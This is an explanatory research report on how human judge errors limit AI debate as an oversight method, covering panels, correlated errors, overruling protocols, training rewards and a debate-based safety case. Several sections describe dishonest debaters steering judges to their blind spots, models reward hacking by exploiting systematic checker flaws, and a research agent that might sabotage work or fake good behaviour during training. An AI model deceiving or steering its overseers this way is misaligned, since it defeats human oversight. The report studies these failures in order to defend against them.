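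An error rate also depends on which questions people are answering. In UK AISI's 2025 post on systematic human errors, Geoffrey Irving points out that assuming people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions means little without a distribution, which specifies how often each question comes up. The distribution could be natural, made up of the questions people normally receive, or debate-induced, made up of the small questions on which debates end once the debaters have learned to play well.

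Suppose that in the review of studies on caffeine and learning, people misjudge 1 percent of the studies, and each misjudged study has a flaw hidden in its statistics. Someone who reads the studies in order will meet one of these about once in every hundred. But trained debaters might end every debate on one of them, and the judge would then always be wrong, even though the error rate across all the studies is still 1 percent.

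A simple bound shows how much steering matters. If no question comes up more than c times as often in debates as it does normally, then:

error rate in debates ≤ c × ε

If ε is 1 percent and c is 10, people are wrong in at most 10 percent of debates. If c is 100, the bound is 100 percent, so they could be wrong in every debate.

The questions in the reading-comprehension experiments fit neither distribution, because the researchers selected them to be hard for hurried readers but unusually clear to careful ones. The debaters could choose what to quote but not the question the judge had to answer at the end.

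Debaters who can choose their questions may prefer unclear ones. According to UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science*, OpenAI's earlier experiments with people showed that malicious debaters could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Michael and colleagues did not find such obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their debaters could settle disputes with quotations, and their questions were less tricky. Accuracy measured on clear questions probably overstates accuracy on the questions that trained debaters would choose.

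Questions that people can answer without help can also inflate reported accuracy. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight method had seemed to help. They suggest that participants often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. People who do this can score well if the model is usually right, but they provide no real check on its answers to questions they can't answer themselves.

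Developers could measure ε on debate-induced questions instead of natural ones, but they would have to repeat the measurement whenever further training changed the debaters' behaviour. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai makes the more basic objection that an experiment can't verify ε, because many of the questions people would be asked in debates have no known answers to check theirs against.

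Irving replies that developers can get more accurate answers to some questions by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time. If they also know the distribution of questions, which he says is hard, they can use those answers to learn something about ε. Otherwise, they can choose ε according to what is competitive, by increasing the error that the protocol has to tolerate until the system stops making progress on its task, then reducing it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing".

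Comparing ordinary judges with expert teams would provide evidence, but it would miss any error that both groups make. Choosing ε based on what is competitive determines how much error the protocol can tolerate, but it doesn't show that people make fewer errors than that. Wei Dai's objection therefore still holds for questions that even experts can't settle reliably.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, adds that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. The error rate in a well-run experiment may therefore be lower than the rate for the same people doing the same task as a daily job.

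### Wrong answer keys

Answer keys contain some wrong answers. Even a judge who always finds the truth will be marked wrong on those questions, so their measured error will equal the share of wrong answers in the key. The reported accuracy is therefore too low.

Pang and colleagues report that QuALITY's answer key differs from the question writer's answer on about 4 percent of questions (274 of 7,620). New readers who checked the key disagreed with it on 10.9 percent of HARD questions. Neither figure directly estimates how often the key is wrong, because the writers and the new readers could also be mistaken.

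After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the answer marked correct really was correct. The debaters rated it completely arguable 10 percent of the time and probably or definitely wrong 3 percent of the time. Counting each arguable answer as half right, the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5 percent, so the lowest error rate to expect on these questions is about 7.5 percent.

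Michael and colleagues' review of wrong judgements suggests a lower error floor. They blamed a bad question in only 13 percent of the wrongly judged human debates, or about 2 percent of all human debates. The share may be this low because judges were trying to choose the answer marked correct, and could sometimes guess what the question writer had in mind even when the writer was mistaken. Michael and colleagues note that the real accuracy ceiling could be above 92.5 percent for a similar reason.

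If a share w of the keys is wrong and the judge's errors are unrelated to them, then for questions with two answers:

measured error = ε × (1 − w) + (1 − ε) × w

Here ε is the judge's true error on whole questions, not single steps. The table gives the formula's solution for each of the two measured error rates.

| Share of wrong keys | True error if the measured error is 12% | True error if the measured error is 16% |
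|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| 4% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| 7.5% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

The smaller corrections are more plausible for Khan and colleagues' 12 percent. The team removed every question on which the writer and the key disagreed, and checked the rest by hand. Their pooled judges also chose the marked answer up to 98 percent of the time, which would be unlikely if 7.5 percent of the marked answers were wrong.

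Even a small share of wrong answer keys prevents an experiment from confirming a very low error rate. If 2 percent of the keys were wrong, a perfect judge would have a measured error of 2 percent, five times the error budget for a hundred steps with free steering. More trials wouldn't help unless someone also corrected the keys.

A wrong key can also hide a judge's error. If most readers misunderstand a passage in the same way, their majority answer becomes the key, and a judge who shares the misunderstanding is marked correct. The reported accuracy then understates systematic errors. This is probably rare for clear questions about short stories, but it could be more common for judgements such as whether a study has serious flaws, where the key would also have to come from people.

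### The number of trials

Showing that a judge's error rate is very low takes many trials, even if the judge never makes a mistake. With an error rate of ε, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 5 percent when ε is about 3/n. A perfect record therefore puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Michael and colleagues ran 154 human debates, and Khan and colleagues collected about 476 judgements of debates. If all of these had been correct, the upper bounds on the error rate would have been 1.9 and 0.6 percent. Counting only Khan and colleagues' 47 different questions would raise their bound to 6.4 percent.

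### Questions to ask of a reported accuracy

- Did the judge decide a whole question or a single disputed step?
- How often did the judge go wrong because the honest debater left out evidence?
- Had the dishonest debaters trained to win against judges like these?
- Did different judges get the same questions wrong?
- Who chose the questions, and could a debater have steered the judge to harder ones?
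- Where did the answer key come from, and what would a perfect judge have scored?
- How many different questions and judges does the figure cover?

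## Testing whether repetition, panels or error-tolerant protocols close the gap

If judges make mistakes independently, a small panel can reduce a 12 percent error rate enough to meet most of the error budgets calculated earlier. But a larger panel is more likely to give the wrong answer when most people make the same mistake. Geoffrey Irving's proposal for dealing with shared mistakes lets a debater overrule some of the human answers, but it also makes some true claims lose.

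### Majority votes

Suppose three judges answer the same small question, and each errs independently with probability ε. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them err:

chance that the majority is wrong = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

For ε = 12 percent this is 4.0 percent. The table extends the calculation to larger panels, using the earlier test values of 12 and 16 percent and the 42 percent error rate of the 92 people who judged technology debates alone.

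| Judges | 12% error, independent | 16% error, independent | 42% error, independent | 12% average error, with shared mistakes on 2% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 16% | 42% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 6.9% | 38% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 3.2% | 35% | 2.9% |
| 11 | 0.08% | 0.37% | 29% | 2.0% |
| 101 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 5% | 2.0% |

If nine judges each err 12 percent of the time, their majority verdict is wrong 0.21 percent of the time. This is within the 0.40 percent error budget for judging all of a hundred steps, and within the 0.52 percent budget for three splits with a stability of 4. Thirteen judges would be enough for a thousand steps. When the judges see only the disputed step and their errors are random, three judges give 96 percent reliability and seven give more than 99 percent.

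Panels also usually need fewer judgements than they have judges, because voting can stop once one side has a majority. With three judges, the third answers only if the first two disagree, so a question takes 2.2 judgements on average. With eleven judges, it takes about seven.

The jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet states that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes later versions with more realistic premises, which also favour larger groups only "in suitable circumstances". Both of Condorcet's conditions can fail in debates. Judges who began with a false belief about technology were right 44 percent of the time after a debate, and a majority of eleven such judges would be right only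 35 percent of the time, even if they erred independently.

### Repetition in the theorems

The random-oracle theorem, which guarantees only 3/5 and 2/5, relies on the same arithmetic. The majority result of three independent debates is wrong at most 35 percent of the time, and that of eleven debates at most 25 percent. Reducing the error to 2 percent takes the 101 debates mentioned earlier, each of which can need nearly 20 million human answers if Bob objects.

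Repetition helps there because each new debate draws new random numbers and new samples of answers. But a mistake that 75 percent of people make will appear at about the same rate in every sample, so further repetition only gives a more precise estimate of that rate.

### When most judges make the same mistake

For the last column of the table, suppose that on 2 percent of questions, 90 percent of people give the wrong answer. On the other questions, each judge errs independently about 10.4 percent of the time, so the average is again 12 percent. A panel of 11 judges almost eliminates the independent errors, but a panel of 11 or even 101 is almost always wrong on those 2 percent of questions.

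Panels would err more often if a debater could find those questions and steer the debate to them. If the questions are scattered at random through arguments, 18 percent of ten-step arguments and 87 percent of hundred-step arguments contain at least one. A dishonest debater who can always steer the debate to one would win that share of debates, however large the panel. For the panel to be right in two-thirds of debates, arguments could have at most 20 steps.

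A panel pushes the error rate on each question towards zero if fewer than half of people get it wrong, and towards 100 percent if more than half do. If 40 percent of people would misjudge a step, a dishonest debater who steers the debate to that step wins 40 percent of the time against a single judge, but only 25 percent of the time against eleven. If 60 percent would misjudge it, the debater wins 60 percent of the time against one judge and 75 percent of the time against eleven. A panel can therefore correct a systematic error that most of its members don't share. For example, ten judges who carry digits will outvote one who never does.

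### Evidence on how far errors coincide

Khan and colleagues' pooled verdicts suggested that judges of reading-comprehension debates mostly make different mistakes, but only some causes of wrong verdicts are specific to one judge. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had misread the question in 17 percent of the wrongly judged human debates and had been persuaded by rhetoric or style in 8 percent. Other judges could often outvote someone who misreads a question. In Khan and colleagues' wrongly judged debates, however, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26 percent of cases, and the debate was hard to follow even for attentive judges in 9 percent. Every judge who reads the same transcript faces these problems, along with the poor quotations behind most of the errors. Adding judges would not improve the quotations, though running the debate again might.

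Judges were much more likely to make the same errors in the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, where 72 percent of those who explained their choice were right about one story and 29 percent about another. If eleven such judges voted independently, the majority would be wrong 6 percent of the time on the first story, compared with 28 percent for a single judge, and 93 percent of the time on the second, compared with 71 percent.

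Manipulation can also push many judges in the same direction. Liu and colleagues tested anchoring (repeating a first impression), flawed logic, jargon and extra length. Each shifted verdicts towards the manipulating side by an estimated 7 to 11 percentage points, though only the combined effect of 8.6 points was statistically significant. On a question that 46 percent of people would get wrong without manipulation, an 8.6-point shift would raise an eleven-person panel's error rate from 39 to 62 percent.

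Some judges were better at resisting manipulation. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence. A checklist might reduce an error that judges share, which adding judges can't do. However, the people who focused on evidence may have been better judges to begin with.

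In the technology debates, three-person votes were right 62.5 percent of the time, while individuals in the same experiments were right about 61 percent. If the individuals' errors had been independent, the votes would have been right about 66 percent of the time, but 72 groups are too few to distinguish 62.5 percent from 66 percent.

The evidence from language models is clearer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small language models could check whether another model's solution to a problem was correct, given a reference answer. The best model agreed with an automatic answer checker 89.55 percent of the time. Majority votes of three models, drawn from the five best, improved on this by just 0.06 percentage points. If the models had erred independently, the votes would have been right about 97 percent of the time. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes by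 the automatic checker, which would count against every model at once, and people may well differ more from each other than these models do. Still, the result is a reason for caution about replacing a human panel with several similar AI judges.

### Measuring the overlap

The correlation between judges' errors, r, is 0 if one judge's mistake on a question makes another's no more likely, and 1 if judges always err together. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an online note that no expert had reviewed when its author posted it, uses r to limit what voting can achieve. Its probability arguments are standard ones. For a very large panel:

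highest possible majority error = rε(1 − ε) / [rε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²]

With ε at 12 percent, this is 0.7 percent for r = 0.01 and 6.8 percent for r = 0.1. In the example with shared mistakes on 2 percent of questions, the correlation is about 0.12 and large panels err 2 percent of the time, but the worst case for the same correlation is about 8 percent. A developer who knows only the average error and the correlation therefore can't tell which error rate to expect.

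In one construction for prover-estimator debate, Alice makes her argument stable by taking a majority over several independent pieces of evidence for each part. If all the pieces rely on the same flawed source, they fail together, and adding more doesn't help. Checking the pieces one at a time won't reveal the problem, because each has the expected error rate. Similarly, the judges on a panel have to be tested on the same questions, because their individual error rates don't show whether they err together.

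### Juries as a defence against steering

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debate is vulnerable to judges' systematic errors because debaters can steer arguments towards the judges' blind spots. He proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors when jurors share a bias.

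Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). "Judge hacking" means exploiting a judge's mistakes to win. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Its open questions about jury design include how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should discuss the debate, and whether juries should include AI systems as well as people.

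Carro and colleagues tested some of this with language models as jurors. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance. When the seven jurors were different models with different assigned backgrounds, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Increasing the panel from three to seven jurors didn't significantly change the final accuracy in either case. These results fit the theory that diversity matters more than size, but the jurors in the mixed panels differed in both model and background, so we can't tell which difference helped.

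The argument for juries is strongest if jurors have different blind spots. A dishonest debater then has to find a step that most jurors will misjudge, which is harder than finding one that a particular judge will misjudge. Nobody has yet measured how much harder this is for debaters trained to win against human juries. UK AISI's research agenda also lists as an open question whether pooling several people's judgements improves the training of AI systems.

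### Letting a debater overrule human answers

Irving's protocol, from UK AISI's 2025 post on systematic human errors, doesn't try to make human answers more accurate. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, without assuming anything about which ones, and accepts a claim only if that many wrong answers couldn't have produced it. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her:

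1. The developers choose ε and a distribution of questions on which to measure it.
2. Bob chooses a classifier, a fixed rule that marks the questions on which he can overrule people. It may mark at most a share ε of questions drawn from that distribution.
3. Alice and Bob debate. If the debate reaches a question that Bob has marked, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. All other human answers stand.
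4. Alice wins if her claim still follows.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every set of changes that Bob could make. Bob has to commit in advance to a rule for which answers he changes, because a debate may end on a single question. If he could wait until that question to decide, he would overrule the answer every time and call it a rare exception.

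Suppose Alice claims that most of 100 studies found that caffeine helps learning. People answer one question about each study, and ε is 5 percent of the questions, so Bob can overrule five answers. If people count 66 studies in favour, Bob can reduce this to 61, and Alice still wins. If they count 53, he can reduce it to 48, and she loses.

This protects against systematic errors. If only 48 studies found a benefit but everyone misreads five others as finding one, asking more people would still give a count of 53. Bob can correct those five answers, so the false claim loses. But if 53 studies did find a benefit, Bob can still overrule five correct answers, and the true claim loses too.

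True claims may need even more support than this suggests, because people's mistakes and Bob's changes can both count against Alice. If 58 of the 100 studies found a benefit, people could miss five and Bob could overrule five more, leaving 48. Her claim is certain to win only if at least 61 studies support it. In general, a true claim is safe if its argument still holds with errors on a share 2ε of the questions.

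### Limits of overruling

Wei Dai's comment on the post raises a more serious problem for true claims. He imagines debating whether a particular program will ever stop, when ε is measured over questions about all possible programs. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them. The same could happen with ordinary questions. If people normally face a million equally common questions and Alice's argument depends on 1,000 of them, an ε of 1 percent lets Bob overrule 10,000 answers, enough to include all 1,000 that Alice needs.

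Wei Dai asks whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate. In the more detailed version of the protocol, he does, so he can choose one that targets Alice's argument. Irving's reply does not address this worry.

Measuring ε only on the caffeine studies, as in the example, avoids the problem but requires the stronger assumption that people misjudge at most 5 percent of those studies. The same tradeoff applies to natural and debate-induced questions. Measuring ε on natural questions may let Bob overrule everything a debate depends on, and avoiding that by measuring it on debate-induced questions requires a stronger assumption about how often people misjudge them.

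The protocol is also difficult for the debaters. Bob has to know which human answers are wrong, or at least which changes would defeat Alice, and Alice needs an argument that survives all of them. In discussing the 2018 theorem, Li and colleagues point out that finding a flawed part of an argument may take far more computing power than creating one, which is "a serious obstacle" for debaters with limited resources. Irving expects that something meaningful would still hold for such debaters, but he is not confident.

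Bob's classifier is also hard to specify, because a list of his decisions on every possible question would be far too long to write down. Irving instead saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a question, the software asks Cliff whether to overrule the human answer, then resets him so that earlier questions can't influence him. Before the debate, it also tests Cliff on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff has to work out a good strategy before he knows how the argument will develop. Building the strategy during the debate might be easier, but different branches of an argument can contain overlapping questions, and Irving doesn't know how to divide Bob's allowance between the branches.

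### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | Errors it can correct | Errors that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same judge again | Slips that vary between attempts | Mistakes the judge always makes | One more judgement each time |
| Asking different judges | Slips, and fixed mistakes that only a minority make | Mistakes that most people make | About 2 to 7 judgements per question for panels of 3 to 11 |
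| Running new debates with new judges | The same, and occasional bad play by the honest debater | Mistakes that most people make, if debaters steer towards them | A whole debate each time |
| Letting Bob overrule answers | Any mistakes, if they affect at most a share ε of questions | Mistakes beyond that share | True claims without enough spare support lose, and nobody has a practical version yet |

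Panels and overruling could work better together than separately. A single judge who errs 12 percent of the time would require an allowance of 12 percent, so Alice would win only if people counted at least 63 of the 100 caffeine studies in her favour. In the example where most people share mistakes on 2 percent of questions, a panel of eleven would remove nearly all the other errors. Bob's allowance could then fall to about 2 percent, and Alice would need only 53 studies. Lowering the allowance this far requires knowing that the shared errors are about 2 percent, and the debate experiments so far are too small to show that.

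## Identifying uses of debate that tolerate frequent judge errors

A judge who is wrong in 10 to 30 percent of debates can still be accurate enough to compare oversight methods or train a model. A comparison only requires that the errors don't favour one method, and training requires that the model can't learn to cause them. A safety argument can allow for some judge error, but nobody knows how much.

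### Comparing methods

Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate (88 percent) than with consultancy (78 percent). That difference can be real even though both error rates, 12 and 22 percent, are far above most of the error budgets calculated earlier.

Some errors affect both methods equally and don't change which one scores higher. If 7.5 percent of the answer keys were wrong, for example, both accuracies would move towards 50 percent, and a measured difference of 10 points would mean a true difference of about 12.

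Comparing methods also takes far less data than confirming an error rate below 0.1 percent, which requires 3,000 flawless judgements. With about 220 independent judgements per method, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 78 and 88 percent accuracy.

The comparison fails if the errors depend on something other than the method. This may have happened in the COVID-19 study, where the researchers picked the debate judges partly for how well they had reasoned in the consultancies.

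Comparing methods before training shows only which one gives better verdicts on untrained models' arguments. The ranking could change once models are trained to win the judge's approval, because a consultant and a pair of debaters may discover different weaknesses in the same judge.

### Why random errors average out in training

In the training studies below, a judge accepts or rejects a model's answer, sometimes after reading another model's criticism. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that earned more than the average reward more likely. What matters is therefore whether right answers earn more than wrong ones on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures this with a number called J:

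J = (chance of accepting a right answer) − (chance of accepting a wrong answer)

If a judge makes random errors 30 percent of the time, it rewards about 700 of every 1,000 right answers and about 300 of every 1,000 wrong ones. J is 0.4, so the average advantage of being right is 40 percent of what it would be with a perfect judge. The model needs more examples to learn the same thing, but training still moves it toward right answers on average.

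Judge accuracy can be a poor guide to J. The table shows four hypothetical judges evaluating a model that is right 80 percent of the time.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 12% | 88% | 12% | 88% | 0.76 |
| Random errors, 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Rejects almost everything | 20% | 5% | 35% | 0.15 |

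If 80 percent of a model's answers are right, a judge who accepts every answer is 80 percent accurate, but the model learns nothing because all its answers get the same reward. A judge who rejects almost every answer is usually wrong, yet the model can still learn from those judgments if right answers are four times as likely to be rewarded as wrong ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models. In one study, a model's score on a maths test rose from 5 to 72 percent even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions. It reached 76 percent with correct rewards. But another model's performance collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent, so an error rate that one model tolerates can be too high for another. Random errors can also lower final accuracy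 when the amount of training is fixed.

These results don't apply to a judge with blind spots. In the controlled experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for instance, the errors changed each time a question was repeated, so the model had no lasting weakness to find.

### Why a model learns to exploit systematic errors

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge recognises every wrong answer except one, which contains a kind of flaw it never detects. The judge is 99 percent accurate, but an answer with that flaw earns a reward every time, while an honest attempt earns one only 60 percent of the time. If the model can produce the flaw on any question, training will favour it until every answer is wrong and the judge accepts them all, which reduces the judge's accuracy to zero. Training with a judge that made random errors 30 percent of the time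 would have produced a better model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect on arithmetic problems by adding chosen errors to a perfect checker. Random errors mostly slowed training. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. The model stopped improving too early when the word was associated with a harmless writing style. When the word was associated with a poor method of arithmetic, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero, although the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another comparison, a pattern of errors with a lower total rate did more damage than one with a higher rate.

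Some systematic errors do less harm. When the checker rejected right answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid the format and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. Accuracy falls more gradually when a model can't trigger the wrong labels at will. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real-world errors in training data as often systematic, so experiments with random errors are probably too optimistic.

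### Two studies with model judges

Two studies from 2026 tested debate as a source of rewards. Both used language models as judges, so their figures aren't estimates of human accuracy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May, measured the quality of the judges' verdicts but did not train a model on them. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge read only the stronger model's defence of its answer, while in debate it also read a critic's view of the solution. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not score well by accepting everything.

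Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no significant effect for the other two. For those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

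Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic claimed. In one pair that did not improve, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge provides the rewards. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed the same throughout. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In the baseline, the judge read only the model's solution. In debate, a second copy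 of the model criticised the solution first and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour, which averages out random errors. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability as the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Despite the averaging, reliability fell steadily in the baseline. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy declined, because it was learning to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its accuracy.

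The model's highest accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent in the baseline, and 77.3 percent when an answer checker gave the rewards. Debate's gain of 2.1 points over the baseline is modest. Preventing accuracy from falling after its peak matters more in practice, because on questions without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

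Debate gave this protection only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting a bias of the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally lead to this unless the rules restrict the players. The limit of up to 150 words prevented it, but it can also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

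*research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports another experiment, in which the model improved while the judge became less reliable. The judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the critic had learned to persuade it to reject correct solutions, but the accuracy of the solutions kept rising. One explanation is that the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, like the judge in the table who rejects almost everything. The result comes from a single training run per method, so it is weak evidence that this kind of judge failure is harmless in general.

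### Predicting the result of training

Judge accuracy measured before training gives a rough idea of whether training will at first improve or worsen the model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, judges with 81 percent accuracy or less made the model worse than it was at the start, while judges with 92 percent or more improved it. People judging debates about stories were 84 and 88 percent accurate, which is between those limits. The limits come from model judges on other tasks, so they wouldn't settle whether human judges would improve a model even if the human accuracies were higher or lower.

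The same measurement can't show how quickly the judge will become less reliable. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, then let the first model answer the criticism. The weaker judge started out less reliable than the normal judge with a single criticism, but its reliability fell at about the same rate, and the model became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge. They suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

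A judge's error rate can also rise as answers become harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. Testing human judges on untrained debaters would miss this effect. Developers would have to repeat the test during training and, where they can, measure the model's own accuracy, which *debate with self play best of n optimization* treats as the result that ultimately matters.

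### A safety argument based on average error

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out how a developer could argue that a system won't cause serious harm even if it sometimes makes mistakes. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then hands over a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four claims:

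1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this share below a slightly higher limit while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that many mistakes.

The limits in these claims apply to the system's answers and actions, so they aren't the judge's per-step error.

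Human error affects the second claim. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counter-argument and has judges decide each one. Debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with much less work, which helps only if the procedure's answers are mostly true. A model simulates the human judges during training, so the developer has to limit both the humans' systematic errors about the world and the model's systematic errors about what the humans would say. Random errors should average out during training, as they do in the studies above.

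The sketch leaves open how low the systematic error has to be. Trial debates in a subject like mathematics could measure that error, but people may make different mistakes on questions where nobody can check the answer. No formula converts a 12 percent error rate in debates about short stories into a limit on this system's mistakes.

Even a good error limit established during training may not last, because the system will meet new kinds of questions and might have behaved well in training only to avoid being changed. The sketch has debaters keep challenging the system's answers and actions after deployment, and developers keep retraining it on the verdicts. This works only if developers can tolerate the mistakes that happen before the next update.

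The argument needs a setting where single mistakes aren't catastrophic, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being bad, and sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions. The agent would take about 10 bad actions on average and almost never reach 50. But more than 99.99 percent of runs would include at least one bad action, so nearly every run would risk catastrophe if a single bad action could cause one.

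Mistakes concentrated in a single run are a problem even when the average rate is low. An average of 1 percent could also mean 99 runs without a mistake and one run in which all 1,000 actions are bad. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights and training data may make AI systems' mistakes more alike than people's. The developer therefore needs to limit bad actions within each run as well as the average rate.

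The sketch checks the final paper more strictly by requiring it to pass several debates in a row. If each debate had an independent 12 percent chance of a wrong result, a false paper would pass three debates 0.2 percent of the time and a true one 68 percent. But a false paper that exploits a blind spot shared by all the judges could pass every time.

### Average error and the worst question

The sketch requires less of the judge than a guarantee for every question would. A single question that people always misjudge breaks such a guarantee, but the safety argument can still hold if the resulting mistakes are rare and do little damage.

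The average still has to cover the questions judges face in debates, so UK AISI's distinction between natural and debate-induced questions matters as much for the safety argument as for the proofs.

If one mistake could be catastrophic, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third is no longer supported because retraining would come too late. The sketch suggests using debate to test many possible actions before the system carries one out, but presents this as only a partial solution.

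For a safety argument, trial debates before training are most useful for finding problems. If people already fall for a certain kind of false argument, a developer should expect trained debaters to use it. Good results in those trials give little evidence about how judges will handle arguments that the debaters have yet to discover.
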